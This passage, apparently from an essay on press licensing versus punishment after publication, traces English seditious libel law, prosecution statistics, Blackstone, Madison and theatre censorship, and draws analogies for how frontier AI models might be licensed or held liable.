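The government's lawyers had argued that the power to search was necessary because "it is better to prevent the publication before than to punish the offender afterwards". Camden answered that if Parliament thought so, "they will revive the Licensing Act". His answer shows that ministers had been using searches partly for prevention in the seventy years since licensing ended. After 1765 they had to rely more on the trial. Camden also thought that libel needed searches less than any other crime because the offender committed it in public and every copy sold was new proof. That was true of the bookseller, but an anonymous author's manuscript might be the only evidence against him.

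### The fight over the jury

On 19 December 1769 the *Public Advertiser* printed an open letter rebuking the king, signed "Junius". Nobody knew who Junius was, so the Attorney General prosecuted people who had printed or sold the letter, including Henry Sampson Woodfall, who printed the *Public Advertiser*, Almon, who sold a reprint, and John Miller, who printed the letter in another paper.

At Woodfall's trial in June 1770, Mansfield told the jury to decide only whether Woodfall had published the letter and whether the innuendoes were correct. After many hours the jurors found him guilty of "printing and publishing only". The word "only" was ambiguous. If the jurors meant that the letter was not criminal, they had gone beyond the question Mansfield left to them, so the court ordered a new trial. The new trial failed because a member of the first jury had taken away the copy of the newspaper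 that the Crown needed as evidence. A different jury acquitted Miller outright.

Joseph Towers had objected to Mansfield's rule in 1764, in a tract reprinted as *Criminal Libel and the Duty of Juries*. He wrote that if judges alone decided what was libellous, the English would have only as much freedom of the press as the Court of King's Bench allowed. Mansfield gave his fullest reply in 1784, after a jury had found William Shipley, the Dean of St Asaph, guilty of publishing a dialogue on parliamentary reform but had declined to say whether it was a libel. Mansfield said that jurors did not know the law, and that if each jury could decide what was criminal, no lawyer could advise a client whether a paper was safe to print.

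Mansfield's rule did not make the law of libel certain, which would have been a good reason for keeping a decision from the jury and would have helped anyone deciding whether to publish. Holt's test of an "ill opinion" of the government covered most political writing, so a printer still had to guess which pieces ministers would prosecute. Folkestone complained in 1811 that judges disagreed with each other about libel, and that the same judge could contradict himself from one trial to the next.

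Parliament settled the argument in 1792 by passing a Libel Act introduced by the Whig leader Charles James Fox. Juries could now give a verdict on the whole case, and judges could no longer direct them to convict merely because the defendant had published the words and the words meant what the prosecutor claimed. Lubasz, in *Public Opinion Comes of Age*, sees the Act as giving the public a larger say in politics after sixty years of dispute. Judges still had a good deal of influence because the Act required them to give the jury their opinion, as in other criminal cases. The judge in Burdett's trial told the jurors that he thought the letter was a libel if Burdett had published it with the intent charged, but that they could disagree.

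The Crown prosecuted seditious libel more often after Fox's Act than before it. A jury convicted Thomas Paine for the second part of *Rights of Man* in December 1792, a few months after the Act passed. Goff is wrong that the Act effectively ended government prosecutions for seditious libel.

The rule that truth was no defence lasted longer. The Libel Act of 1843 let a defendant in a criminal libel case plead that his words were true and that their publication benefited the public. An Irish court held in 1846 that this defence did not extend to seditious libel. Under the Act, a publisher whose staff had issued a libel without his knowledge could also escape conviction by proving that he had taken due care. This moved the law from something close to strict liability towards negligence, with the burden of proof on the publisher.

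During the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, judges narrowed the crime of seditious libel until the prosecutor had to prove that the defendant intended to cause violence or public disorder. It was almost unused by the time Parliament abolished it in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009.

### How often the Crown prosecuted

Folkestone gave the House of Commons the figures he could find for *ex officio* informations. The fullest later study is Philip Harling's *The Law of Libel and the Limits of Repression, 1790–1832* (2001). Harling's totals from the King's Bench records are 73 indictments and 166 informations, according to Navickas's *Political trials and the suppression of popular radicalism in England, 1799-1820* (2018).

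| Period | What the count covers | Cases | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1761–1791 | Informations for libel | 70 | 2.3 | Folkestone |
| 1801–1806 | Informations for libel | 14 | 2.3 | Folkestone |
| 1807 | Informations for libel | 0 | 0 | Folkestone |
| 1808–1810 | Informations for libel | 42 | 14 | Folkestone |
| 1790–1832 | Indictments and informations for seditious or blasphemous libel | 239 | 5.6 | Harling |

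Prosecutions came in bursts, which the average for 1790 to 1832 obscures. Folkestone's 42 informations all date from a three-year period and named more than seventy people. The King's Bench received another fifty informations and indictments in 1819 and 1820, after the Manchester killings. Neither series covers 1695 to 1760, so they can't show how heavily the government relied on prosecution just after licensing ended. Rushton's study of courts in northern England does cover those years, but it deals with spoken words. He finds that prosecutions for seditious speech fell after 1700, except during the panics over Stuart risings, and suggests that the authorities may have become more concerned about print. If he is right, officials still regarded print as the greater danger, although Locke had wanted the law to treat print and speech alike.

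Most prosecutions did not end in prison. Navickas cites Harling's finding that only 20 per cent of libel cases from 1808 to 1812 led to a sentence. From 1817 to 1822, the height of the repression, courts convicted and imprisoned 38 per cent of those prosecuted.

Many other texts never reached a court. Local magistrates sent pamphlets and newspapers to the Home Office, which asked the government's law officers whether to prosecute. Navickas found seventy political cases between 1808 and 1820 in the books recording the law officers' opinions. The officers recommended an information in thirteen. Six of these date from 1812 and concerned unlawful oaths, illegal assemblies and disturbances during the Luddite machine-breaking, so at most seven were for libel. The officers often doubted that they could prove what a text meant or that a jury would find it criminal.

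Court records also omit some of what the government did. In 1817 Parliament suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review an imprisonment, and the Home Secretary could then arrest suspected radicals with no guarantee of a trial. Navickas counts nearly a hundred prosecutions at the county assizes after the Manchester killings, many of them for conspiracy or disturbing the peace. Ministers who felt seriously threatened used other powers besides the law of libel. That weakens the claim that punishment after publication was enough, although much of their fear in those years was of mass meetings rather than print.

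### What did so few prosecutions deter?

Two informations a year were very few for a press of this size. History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century* reports that the number of newspapers printed annually in England rose from under a million in 1690 to fourteen million in 1780. The law did not frighten people out of the newspaper business. But prosecutions may have been few either because printers were so afraid that they rarely broke the law, or because ministers put up with most of what they printed.

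Printers had reason to fear a prosecution even if it failed. The charge, called an information, could stay pending for years. The printer paid for his own defence whatever the verdict, and from 1808 a judge could have him arrested and held until he gave bail. Harling calls the law of libel "a formidable instrument of repression" for this reason. Sentences could also be severe. Folkestone cited the proprietor and publisher of the *Independent Whig*, who each got three years in country jails far from their business, while a man convicted at Winchester of assault with intent to rape had recently got two years.

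Harling also found that the authorities all but abandoned the law because it was unreliable. Some people it threatened left the country. Nathaniel Mist, a journalist who supported the Stuarts, went to France in 1728, as Wilkes did later. Others learned to write in ways that were hard to prosecute. In 1794 Daniel Isaac Eaton stood trial for printing a story about a tyrannical gamecock whose head a farmer cuts off. The prosecutors said the bird stood for George III. Eaton's lawyer replied that nobody could take that king for a tyrant, and that the prosecutors had invented the libel. The jury acquitted Eaton. The law did deter him from calling the king a tyrant in plain words, but readers had little trouble understanding him.

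A trial could also spread the text it was meant to suppress. Prosecutors read the offending passages aloud in court, newspapers reported them, and publishers sold accounts of the trial. In 1817 juries acquitted the publisher William Hone in three trials on successive days, which made his banned parodies famous. In October 1818 the law officers advised against prosecuting the printer of a radical handbill because the workers' agitation had died down and a trial, especially a failed one, might revive it.

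The law probably worked best on people with an established business to lose, such as a bookseller with stock, premises and friends who had stood surety. It worked badly on those who were willing to go to prison for publishing. Richard Carlile, who published the *Republican*, spent six years in Dorchester gaol from 1819, about half of them because he would not pay his fine. He edited the paper from his cell. His wife and sister kept the shop open until they too went to prison, and volunteers from around the country then took their places.

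## Did the harms feared from an unlicensed press follow?

Prosecutions were rare after 1695, so most of what ministers and clergy disliked stayed on sale. Defenders of licensing had long predicted that this would lead to heresy, another civil war and the collapse of the government. Some of them thought punishing an author after publication could not repair the damage.

### What the defenders of licensing predicted

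Parliament set out its fears in the opening words of the Licensing Act, reproduced on British History Online. It complained that heretical and seditious books dishonoured God, turned people against the king and endangered "the peace of these Kingdomes". It blamed the "general licentiousnes of the late times", meaning the civil war and the republic that followed. Press control had collapsed in 1641 and the fighting began in 1642, so royalists thought the two were obviously connected.

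Roger L'Estrange had taken part in a later burst of uncontrolled printing. Hetet's *Roger L'Estrange and No Blinde Guides, 1660* describes the pamphlet war that L'Estrange and Milton fought in the months before Charles II returned. L'Estrange held that freedom of the press and the pulpit was enough "to embroyl the best ordered Government in the world". The harm he feared was vast but partly reversible. The monarchy fell in 1649 and was restored in 1660, though the deaths in between could not be undone.

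The clergy worried more about souls. *A Letter to a Member of Parliament*, the anonymous 1699 pamphlet that compared print to a contagion, makes their case at length. It argues that God had made the ruler guardian of the national Church. In its view, a heretical speech reached only the people present, who forgot much of it, while a book was "a standing Monument and Record" that conveyed the whole heresy to its readers and to later generations. It adds that learned men had no time to answer every bad pamphlet, and that an answer might not reach the people who had read the original, or might reach them only once their pride was committed to the error. It also warns that readers would take the government's silence about a book as approval.

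The author then described the steps of a prosecution. Somebody had to identify the writer and put up with being called an informer. A magistrate had to accept the accusation, and the prosecutor might never recover his costs. Even then, the writer could recant and start again under a disguise. A missing licence made conviction easy and warned readers that the book might be dangerous.

If people who died in heresy were damned, punishing the author later could not help a reader who had already died a heretic. The *Letter* makes this point less starkly, and it is inconsistent about the Church. It warns that heretical printing could destroy the foundations of true religion, but also says that God would protect that religion by hidden means if rulers failed. Its political prediction is easier to check. The *Letter* says that unlicensed printing had so far hurt mainly religion, but that "a small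 tract of Time" would show what it could do to the monarchy.

Opponents of licensing also feared an irreversible harm. The deist Matthew Tindal argued in 1698 that a tyrant who controlled the press would let nothing appear in defence of the people's rights. Eventually a generation would grow up "with the Opinion of being born Slaves" and not know what it had lost.

The Whig writer John Oldmixon disputed the claim that punishment came too late. He wrote in 1714 that "Pamphlets work slowly" and that one pamphlet often spoils the effect of another, so the state had time to find the publisher. He made an exception for ballads and halfpenny papers, whose titles alone could stir up a crowd. He wanted to curb the people who hawked them, but he did not ask for licensing.

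### How much more did people print?

The broadest counts come from the English Short Title Catalogue, a database of surviving early printed works. Robertson searched it in 2020 and counted every edition from all countries, though the great majority came from England, Scotland or Ireland. The catalogue treats a newspaper as one title however many issues it ran to, so issues have to be counted separately.

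| Measure | Before licensing ended | Afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles in a year | 1,434 in 1670; 1,389 in 1686; average of 1,749 in 1691–1694 | 3,001 in 1715; 2,112 in 1718 | Robertson |
| Issues of periodicals in a year | 367 in 1642 | About four times as many in 1700; just over 2,300 in 1710 | Earlier counts cited by Robertson |
| Printing presses in London | 50 in 1695 | 150 in 1705 | Kazan |
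| Newspapers | Only the official *London Gazette* in early 1695 | Three more in wide circulation by the end of 1695 | Kazan |

Output in 1715 was 72 per cent above the average for the early 1690s, which was already unusually high because of the arguments that followed the Revolution. Output then fell for several years but stayed well above its usual level before 1695.

Over longer periods the growth looks smaller. England produced 71,385 titles between 1651 and 1700 and 88,450 in the next fifty years, a rise of 24 per cent. Scotland's output more than tripled and Ireland's grew fivefold. These totals don't isolate the effect of licensing, because the earlier half-century includes years without it, from 1679 to 1685 and after 1695. Robertson also estimates that the number of books printed per inhabitant of the British Isles rose from 4.3 to 6.9 between the two periods. This assumes that the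 average print run grew from 500 copies to 600. With 500 throughout, the later figure would be about 5.7.

The growth of newspapers is harder to doubt. According to Kazan, they sold 44,000 copies a week by 1704, and about two dozen provincial papers had started by the mid-1720s. The end of the Act made the provincial papers possible, because the Act had confined printing to London, York and the two universities. A printer was working in Bristol by the month the Act expired, and others followed in Shrewsbury and Exeter within three years.

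Other changes also encouraged more printing. England was at war with France for most of the period from 1689 to 1713, and a general election came at least every three years. When Parliament lengthened the maximum interval to seven years in 1716, political print declined. More people could also read. Robertson cites figures showing that literacy among London women rose from 22 per cent in 1670 to 56 per cent in 1730. Some of the extra print would probably have appeared even if licensing had continued, much of it without a licence.

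### Heresy and the outcry over Tindal

The clergy were right that unorthodox books would appear. Locke published *The Reasonableness of Christianity* within months of the Act's expiry, and in 1696 John Toland's *Christianity Not Mysterious* argued that the Bible contained no true mysteries. The *Letter* lists both books among the evils of the press. A Middlesex grand jury formally accused Locke's book in 1697, but nobody punished him. William Trumbull, a Secretary of State, had complained in the summer of 1695 that "London swarmes with seditious Pamphletts".

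Parliament responded with the Blasphemy Act of 1698. It applied to anyone brought up as a Christian who denied the Trinity, the truth of Christianity or the divine authority of the Bible. A first conviction barred the offender from public office, and a second brought three years in prison. An offender could escape the first penalty by recanting in court within four months, which explains why the *Letter* complained about recantations. The *Letter* also objected that the Act left other doctrines unprotected. Archbishop William Wake and his allies tried to pass a stricter law in 1721 but lacked the votes in the Lords.

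Robertson's catalogue searches give some idea of how far heresy spread in print. Titles mentioning Socinianism, which denied the Trinity, surged between 1690 and 1700 and then became less common. The surge began while licensing was still in force. Robertson attributes it partly to the Toleration Act of 1689, which let many Protestants worship outside the Church of England and encouraged some writers to go further than it allowed. Because the search also picks up books written against Socinianism, it measures the size of the dispute rather than the number of heretics.

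Tindal's *The Rights of the Christian Church* (1706) caused the greatest outcry. It denied that the Church had any authority independent of the state. Wake, then a bishop, wrote in 1708 that it had "done more hurt among the gentlemen & perhaps nobility too" than any other recent book. A clergyman, Samuel Hilliard, tried to prosecute a bookseller for selling it, but the attempt failed and may have increased sales. Another opponent, William Oldsworth, then published an imaginary trial of Tindal. In 1710 the House of Commons had the public hangman burn the book.

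Barber (2013), in *‘Why don't those lazy priests answer the book?’*, uses these disputes to show that, after licensing ended, people disagreed about whether the government, the Church or private citizens should start prosecutions, and about how much publicity a trial needed to deter others.

In 1711 the clergy's assembly, Convocation, was still blaming the end of licensing for the spread of "wicked Books" and asking Queen Anne for a new law. By its own standards, part of the prediction had come true. Historical evidence cannot show whether those books damned anyone. The Church itself was not ruined, since it remained the established Church and its bishops kept their seats in the Lords. Most people today would not count the spread of Locke's or Toland's opinions as harm, but that reflects a change in values and does not mean that the clergy misjudged what an unlicensed press would print.

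### Sacheverell's sermon and the riots

The worst disorder over a publication in these years came from the Church's own defenders. On 5 November 1709 Henry Sacheverell, a High Church clergyman, preached at St Paul's Cathedral against "false brethren", whom he accused of betraying the Church by tolerating Dissenters, the Protestants outside it. He also attacked the idea that subjects might resist their rulers, on which the Revolution of 1688 depended. By the usual estimate, the printed sermon sold around 100,000 copies. Its publisher, Henry Clements, was one of the two booksellers behind the 1699 *Letter* calling for restraint of the press.

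The Whig ministry had the Commons impeach Sacheverell, that is, prosecute him before the House of Lords. The trial opened at the end of February 1710. On the night of 1 March, crowds of his supporters wrecked Dissenters' meeting houses in London and burned the furnishings in the street until soldiers dispersed them. The Lords convicted him by 69 votes to 52, banned him from preaching for three years and ordered the sermon burned. The Tories won a large majority in the election that autumn, and by 1713 Sacheverell was preaching to the House of Commons.

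Print clearly helped make Sacheverell famous, but it does not explain the riots well. He had first delivered the sermon aloud, and press licensing had never applied to preaching. The printed text was on sale for about three months without a riot, and the violence came in the first week of the trial. The attempt to punish him therefore did at least as much to cause the riots as the publication did.

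Licensing might not have stopped Sacheverell's sermon either. Under the old Act, the Bishop of London was one of the licensers for religious works, and the bishop in 1709, Henry Compton, later voted to acquit Sacheverell.

### Civil war and the fall of the government

Supporters of the exiled Stuarts, known as Jacobites, rebelled in 1715 and 1745. The first rising began in Scotland and spread to northern England, where the rebels surrendered at Preston. In the second, Charles Edward Stuart's army marched as far south as Derby before turning back, and government troops destroyed it at Culloden in 1746. These were serious wars, and Jacobites used the press, but the Hanoverian dynasty and Parliament survived both.

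The number of titles peaked in 1715, the year of the rebellion, a new king's first general election and fierce disputes over the fallen Tory ministry. A defender of licensing could treat the peak as evidence that print fed the rebellion, but people also publish more when there is more to argue about. Robertson argues that print grew in the 1640s and the years after 1679 as much because of political crises as because controls had lapsed, so L'Estrange may have mistaken an effect of civil conflict for its cause.

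Licensing had not prevented rebellion. James II's supporters fought in Scotland in 1689, when both kingdoms still censored the press before publication. The Revolution of 1688, the one successful overthrow of a government in this period, also happened under the Licensing Act. William of Orange brought a mobile printing press when he invaded, as Black (2024) notes in *Alex W. Barber. The Restraint of the Press in England, 1660–1715*, a review of a later book by Barber.

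None of this proves that print was politically harmless. The stamp duty of 1712, a tax on newspapers and short pamphlets, closed some papers. After the rising of 1715, the Whig ministry cracked down on Tory newspapers, and even Toland, who had suffered for his own books, proposed rules for the news press. Nobody can say how the Jacobites would have done without these measures. Still, the record is evidence against the belief that the state could not survive without a licenser.

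### Turbulence or a lasting gain?

In that book, *The Restraint of the Press in England, 1660-1715* (2022), Barber denies that England moved from complete control of the press to complete freedom. He describes a divided country where many people wanted more control. Booksellers censored themselves, and in calm periods the government worked with them to police the trade and avoided punishing them. Whigs who praised toleration were ready to restrain High Church critics. Barber sees Sacheverell's trial as an example of this, an attempt to make it illegal to say that the Church was in danger.

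Such demands are well documented. In a pamphlet of about 1712, an anonymous "Young Gentleman of the Temple" proposed a new licensing act that would have met several of the Commons' objections of 1695. It would have banned fees, set licensers a time limit and given Dissenters a part in licensing their own religious books. Parliament did not adopt it. Black lists five attempts to revive licensing between 1697 and 1712, although Archbishop Tenison's press bills did not include licensing.

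Robertson reaches a more favourable verdict. He defends a modified version of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's claim that a "public sphere" formed in England around 1695, in which private people debated public affairs and put pressure on the government. He admits the debate was often rude and that politicians paid writers to manipulate it. But he cites the large amount of print, the radical authors who could now publish, and the failure of every effort to bring licensing back. Barber thinks Tindal had too little support to establish a free press as policy. Robertson replies that England already had one, since most people at the time understood the liberty of the press to mean the end of licensing.

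Reviewers have criticized Barber's case. Black accepts his emphasis on religion but suspects that he overstates it and gives too little weight to political events. Black also doubts Habermas's term "public sphere", because many people had no part in it. Manning (2024), in *The Restraint of the Press in England, 1660–1715*, thinks that Barber exaggerates how far the liberal story still dominates historians' work, but praises the evidence in the last three chapters, which cover the years of the Sacheverell affair.

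The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Barber mostly describes what people wanted and feared, while Robertson measures what they were able to print. A turbulent country can still have a freer press, and England had been at least as turbulent under licensing. Robertson's evidence counts for more in judging whether disaster followed, because demands for control show that people were still afraid, not that their fears were justified.

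### What a failed prediction can show

The defenders of licensing knew that the law would still punish authors without it, but they claimed that punishment would come too late to save Church and state. After licensing ended, England relied on punishment, along with taxes and troops. Church and state survived, so I think the claim failed a fair test.

L'Estrange and his allies relied heavily on one terrible example, in which uncontrolled printing came shortly before a war, and they gave little thought to whether the crisis that led to the war had also produced the printing. A later forecast of irreversible harm deserves the same suspicion if it is based on a single frightening sequence of events. The English case is a much weaker reason to doubt a forecast based on experiments or a known physical process.

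England's survival is also weak evidence that the risk was small. Suppose unlicensed printing had a one-in-five chance of bringing down the state. England would still have survived four times out of five, and people would then have dismissed the warnings as foolish. Yet a one-in-five chance of irreversible harm might have justified a good deal of precaution.

Finally, persuading readers to act takes time. Opponents can use that time to publish a reply, and the government can use it to arrest the ringleaders or send troops. England's experience after 1695 is therefore weak evidence about harms that don't depend on persuading readers, such as a cyberattack by someone using an AI model.

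## What did Blackstone argue, and was he right?

England had been without a book licenser for more than seventy years when William Blackstone defended the absence of licensing on principle. Blackstone had been Oxford's first professor of English law, and generations of lawyers in Britain and America learned the subject from his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*. He discussed the press in the fourth volume, published in 1769, at the end of a chapter on offences against the public peace.

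### The passage in the *Commentaries*

Blackstone discusses press freedom as part of his account of libel. The law punishes libels, he explains, because they may provoke the victim to revenge and so break the peace. An abusive private letter is therefore a crime, and so is a true accusation, since either can start a fight. A civil suit for damages, however, fails if the accusation is true, because the plaintiff "has received no private injury". Most proposals for AI liability resemble the civil suit, which required that a text had wronged somebody, but Blackstone was defending the criminal law, which punished people for what a text might lead to.

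He then answers the complaint that so much punishment must infringe the liberty of the press, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel*. He writes that this liberty consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and does not protect anyone from punishment for criminal matter after it is published. Anyone may publish what he pleases, he says, but a man who publishes something "improper, mischievous, or illegal" must "take the consequence of his own temerity".

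Blackstone's main complaint about licensing is that it makes one man "the arbitrary and infallible judge of all controverted points". "Infallible" is a fair word, since the public could hardly correct a licenser's mistake about a text it had never seen. A court, by contrast, condemns a text that people have already read, after what Blackstone calls "a fair and impartial trial". He objects to who decides as much as to when, so a licensing panel with a right of appeal would meet part of his objection.

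Blackstone also argues that punishment leaves people's wills free and penalises only the abuse of that freedom, so they may hold any opinion in private. He quotes "a fine writer", Jonathan Swift, whose giant king in *Gulliver's Travels* says that a man may keep poisons in his closet but may not sell them as cordials. The book is an awkward authority for this argument. Although no licenser had read it, its publisher, Benjamin Motte, toned down the riskier passages before it came out in 1726 because he feared prosecution.

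Blackstone admits that licensing had one plausible argument in its favour, that it prevented daily abuse of the press. He replies that this argument fails once the courts make sure that nobody can abuse the press "without incurring a suitable punishment", whereas a press under an inspector can never serve any good purpose. Both claims go too far. Newton's *Principia* appeared in 1687 with a licence printed on its title page, so a licensed press could serve a good purpose. And the courts could not always punish abuse. "Junius" published his letter to the king in the same year as Blackstone's fourth volume, and the government never found out who he was. Blackstone's reply therefore works only if officials can find the offender and some available penalty is large enough for the harm. He did not consider harms for which no punishment would be suitable.

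Blackstone also kept most of the licensers' standards. His list of punishable libels includes blasphemous, schismatical and seditious ones, and he supported punishing "any dangerous or offensive writings" that a court found to have a harmful tendency. The Commons had complained in 1695 that the Licensing Act left "offensive" undefined, and Blackstone didn't define it either.

Scholars disagree about whether Blackstone described the law of his time correctly. According to Bird (2016), the conventional view is that he faithfully summarised what the common law had always held. *Liberties of Press and Speech*, Bird's book, disputes the claim that no evidence from late eighteenth-century England contradicts Blackstone's definition, and argues that there is plenty. Robertson, however, found that most people in the decades after 1695 took the liberty of the press to mean the end of licensing. Both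 could be right if the phrase gained a wider meaning over the century. In that case, Blackstone was taking one side in an argument that the prosecutions of the 1760s had made urgent.

### Mansfield and the Dean of St Asaph

Lord Mansfield used the same definition for a different purpose in 1784, in the case of William Shipley, the Dean of St Asaph. Shipley's lawyer, Thomas Erskine, asked for a new trial because the judge had not let the jury decide whether the dialogue Shipley had published was a libel. Mansfield refused on 16 November, according to the title page of the printed judgment, *An authentic copy of the judgement*. The case summary *Tasks of Jury and Judge in Defamation Trial* quotes him as saying that press freedom meant "printing without any previous licence, subject to the consequence of law".

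Mansfield took the definition of press freedom that Blackstone had used against licensers and used it to answer a complaint about trials. If press freedom is only the absence of a licenser, nothing that happens in court can infringe it, even if a judge takes the main question away from the jury. Mansfield's version omits Blackstone's condition that the trial be fair and impartial.

In the same judgment, Mansfield called a licentious press Pandora's box. In the myth, nobody can put the evils back, so the comparison suits an argument for licensing better than one for punishment after publication.

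Shipley eventually went free because the court decided that the charge as drafted did not describe a crime. By then he had been under prosecution for more than a year.

### Madison's objection

Fear of prison may silence a writer as effectively as a licenser's refusal. English critics saw this early. Joseph Towers, in *Criminal Libel and the Duty of Juries*, thought press freedom "too strong to be battered down" directly, but feared that judges' rulings on libel could undermine it until it was worth very little. Philip Furneaux, a Dissenting minister who published letters to Blackstone in 1770, objected to punishing opinions for their tendency to cause harm, because that meant punishing a man "before he is guilty, for fear he should be guilty". His point weakens Blackstone's contrast between prevention and punishment, because a conviction for seditious libel also rested on a guess about what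 the words might cause.

The best-known version of the objection comes from the United States. In July 1798 Congress passed the Sedition Act, which punished "false, scandalous, and malicious" writing against the government with up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $2,000. Its supporters relied on Blackstone's definition. According to First Amendment Watch's *History Speaks*, the Virginia politician Henry Lee argued that the First Amendment protected only the freedom known to English common law, which was freedom from restraint before publication. Lee added that a government entitled to punish resistance could also punish speech that might incite it, without waiting for the resistance itself.

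James Madison's *Report on the Virginia Resolutions* (1800) called this reading of the amendment "a mockery". Madison argued that a law punishing publications would have "a similar effect" to one restraining them in advance, so banning only advance restraint protected very little.

Madison thought the English accepted a narrower press freedom because they feared the king and trusted Parliament. Their constitution guarded only against royal power, so it could secure no more than freedom from the king's licensers. Americans had limited their legislature as well, so their press needed protection from penalties that Congress might impose. Madison overstated the contrast, since Parliament itself had enacted licensing in 1662 and kept renewing it. But he was right that Blackstone's definition gives no protection against a legislature that makes criticism a crime.

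The Sedition Act was milder than the common law in one respect, because a defendant could escape punishment by proving that his words were true. Madison thought this helped little, since proving even simple facts in court against the government is a burden, and much political writing consists of opinions, inferences and guesses that nobody can prove in court. The Act would also stay in force through two elections to the House of Representatives, when voters had to decide whether the people in office deserved their contempt.

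One of the first prosecutions supports Madison only in part. In October 1798 a jury convicted Matthew Lyon, a congressman from Vermont, over published attacks on President John Adams. He spent four months in jail, and his constituents re-elected him while he was there. They could still read his attacks, which a licenser would have blocked, but the penalty may well have silenced other writers whose names nobody knows.

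Madison wrote that officials whose reputations suffered could sue under the same laws and in the same courts as anyone else, but he objected to a government punishing criticism of itself. His objection applies strongly to the arrangement Blackstone defended, and much less to making a developer pay a hospital for damage that the developer's model helped to cause.

Later American lawyers mostly followed Madison. In his 1803 American edition, *Blackstone's Commentaries*, St. George Tucker set Blackstone's text beside Virginia's declaration that only despotic governments restrain the press. Schafer's *An American Freedom* examined twelve nineteenth-century American legal treatises and found that their writers did not adopt Blackstone's view. Schafer was defending modern protections against libel suits, so he had a stake in the answer.

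### The theatre, 1737 to 1968

For 231 years, England licensed plays but not books. If Madison was right that punishment after publication has a similar effect to licensing, books and plays should have fared about equally there.

In the 1730s small London theatres were staging satires on Sir Robert Walpole's ministry, several of them by Henry Fielding. In 1737 Walpole read the Commons passages from *The Golden Rump*, an obscene farce about the royal family that a theatre manager had given him. Some suspected Walpole had commissioned it. Parliament then passed an Act requiring managers to send every new play to the Lord Chamberlain, an officer of the royal household, at least fourteen days before the first performance. He could ban a play without giving a reason.

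Lord Chesterfield opposed the bill in the House of Lords with an argument very close to Blackstone's. He said that the courts could already punish the people responsible for a seditious play, and that authors and actors should answer to known laws and a jury, not to "the arbitrary will and pleasure of any one man". Blackstone's objection to a sole judge would apply equally to the Lord Chamberlain, but his passage on liberty covers only the press.

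Defenders of theatre licensing claimed that performances are more dangerous than print. A parliamentary committee gave the fullest version of this argument in 1909. It thought that actors make an idea more vivid than print can, and that audience members feel each other's excitement, which strengthens the effect. A reader is usually alone and can put the book down. An indecent or provocative play might do its harm on the first night.

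The first serious test came in 1739, when the Lord Chamberlain banned Henry Brooke's *Gustavus Vasa* from the stage. The play was a tragedy about a Swedish rebel, and its wicked minister resembled Walpole. Brooke printed it instead and sold it to hundreds of subscribers. Ministers could have prosecuted him for libel, but they left him alone. The Lord Chamberlain, who had to act in advance, had suppressed the same text that ministers let pass when they could act after publication. Fielding gave up the stage and later wrote novels, which needed no licence.

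The law continued to treat plays more strictly than books. Parliament rewrote the theatre law in 1843 and let the Lord Chamberlain ban a play whenever he thought it necessary for the preservation of "good manners, decorum, or of the public peace". English readers could buy Ibsen's *Ghosts*, in which a son inherits syphilis, by the end of the 1880s, but no theatre could stage it for the general public until 1914. George Bernard Shaw published *Mrs Warren's Profession*, his play about a brothel owner, in 1898, but it had no public performance in England until 1925. Publishers could still be jailed for what they sold, however. In 1889 a court sentenced the elderly publisher Henry Vizetelly to three months in prison for selling translations of Zola's novels.

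In the decades before 1909, the Lord Chamberlain's office refused fewer than one play in a hundred. That figure doesn't include plays that the system deterred people from writing, or cuts that managers and officials agreed in private. Theatre managers mostly liked the system, because a licensed play was unlikely to bring trouble with the police. But a licence didn't protect them completely. In 1907 the Lord Chamberlain suspended Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Mikado*, which had been playing since 1885, to avoid offending a visiting Japanese prince.

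The 1909 committee proposed making licences optional. A manager could apply for one and gain some security, or put on the play without one and risk prosecution. The government did not act on the proposal, and compulsory licensing survived for almost sixty more years.

The Theatres Act 1968 replaced the licensing of plays with a criminal offence of presenting an obscene performance. It allowed a defence that the play served the public good, and required the Attorney General's consent for a prosecution. The musical *Hair*, which had a nude scene, opened in London the day after the Act took effect. Prosecutions have been very rare since. The most famous, over a simulated rape in *The Romans in Britain*, was a private case brought under a different law because the Attorney General had refused his consent. It collapsed in 1982.

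So the two systems had different effects. Taste was changing quickly in the 1960s, which explains some of what followed 1968, but it can't explain why bookshops sold one play for decades while theatres could not perform it. The harm that the 1909 committee feared from live performance did not occur after 1968.

### Why timing might matter, for books and for AI

American lawyers have tried hardest to explain the difference between restraining publication beforehand and punishing it afterwards, because their courts treat prior restraints as especially suspect. Thomas Emerson's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955) gives the fullest list of reasons. Emerson stresses that these reasons concern the form of control, so a government might lawfully punish a publication and still have no right to screen it beforehand.

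In *Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint* (Minnesota Law Review, 1981), Vincent Blasi argues that licensing and a court order against a single text both encourage overuse and make someone judge a text in the abstract, before anyone has reacted to it. He adds that a rule requiring permission treats speech as an abnormally dangerous activity and speakers as people who cannot be trusted to decide for themselves.

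John Jeffries disagreed in *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983). He accepted that requiring official clearance for everything before publication is dangerous, but attributed the danger to the requirement's enormous reach. He argued that a court order can threaten speech less than a criminal law does, because the order specifies exactly what one person is forbidden to do, while a vague statute frightens everybody. Scordato (1989) went further and found the usual justifications for the doctrine logically incoherent. Jeffries's criticism still offers little support for a licensing agency, because he was defending court orders.

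The reasons are worth testing separately, because an authority that reviews a few AI models a year is quite different from one that reads every book.

Emerson first objects to how much a licenser must inspect. Harmless texts need approval along with offensive ones, whereas a prosecutor sees only what somebody complains about. In the theatre, the licensing office approved more than ninety-nine plays for each one it refused. This objection is much weaker if the authority reviews only frontier models. It becomes stronger if legislators keep lowering the threshold for review, or if officials start to judge everything a model might write when their concern is whether it can break into computer networks. Refusing one model would also prevent much more than refusing one pamphlet did, because millions of people might have used the model for ordinary work.

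A censor's incentives also favour suppression. A licenser can suppress a text "by a simple stroke of the pen", as Emerson puts it, while a prosecutor has to find time, staff and money. A censor's career also depends on finding things to suppress. Benno Schmidt adds in *Prior Restraint and Censorship* that officials who review everything in advance tend to suppress when in doubt. The treatment of *Gustavus Vasa* fits this well, as does the dismissal of two licensers around 1690 for books they had approved. Emerson's claim that such systems move "irresistibly" towards absurd excess fits England's unpaid book licensers less well, since they often didn't finish reading what they approved. He concedes that nobody had properly studied the psychology of censors.

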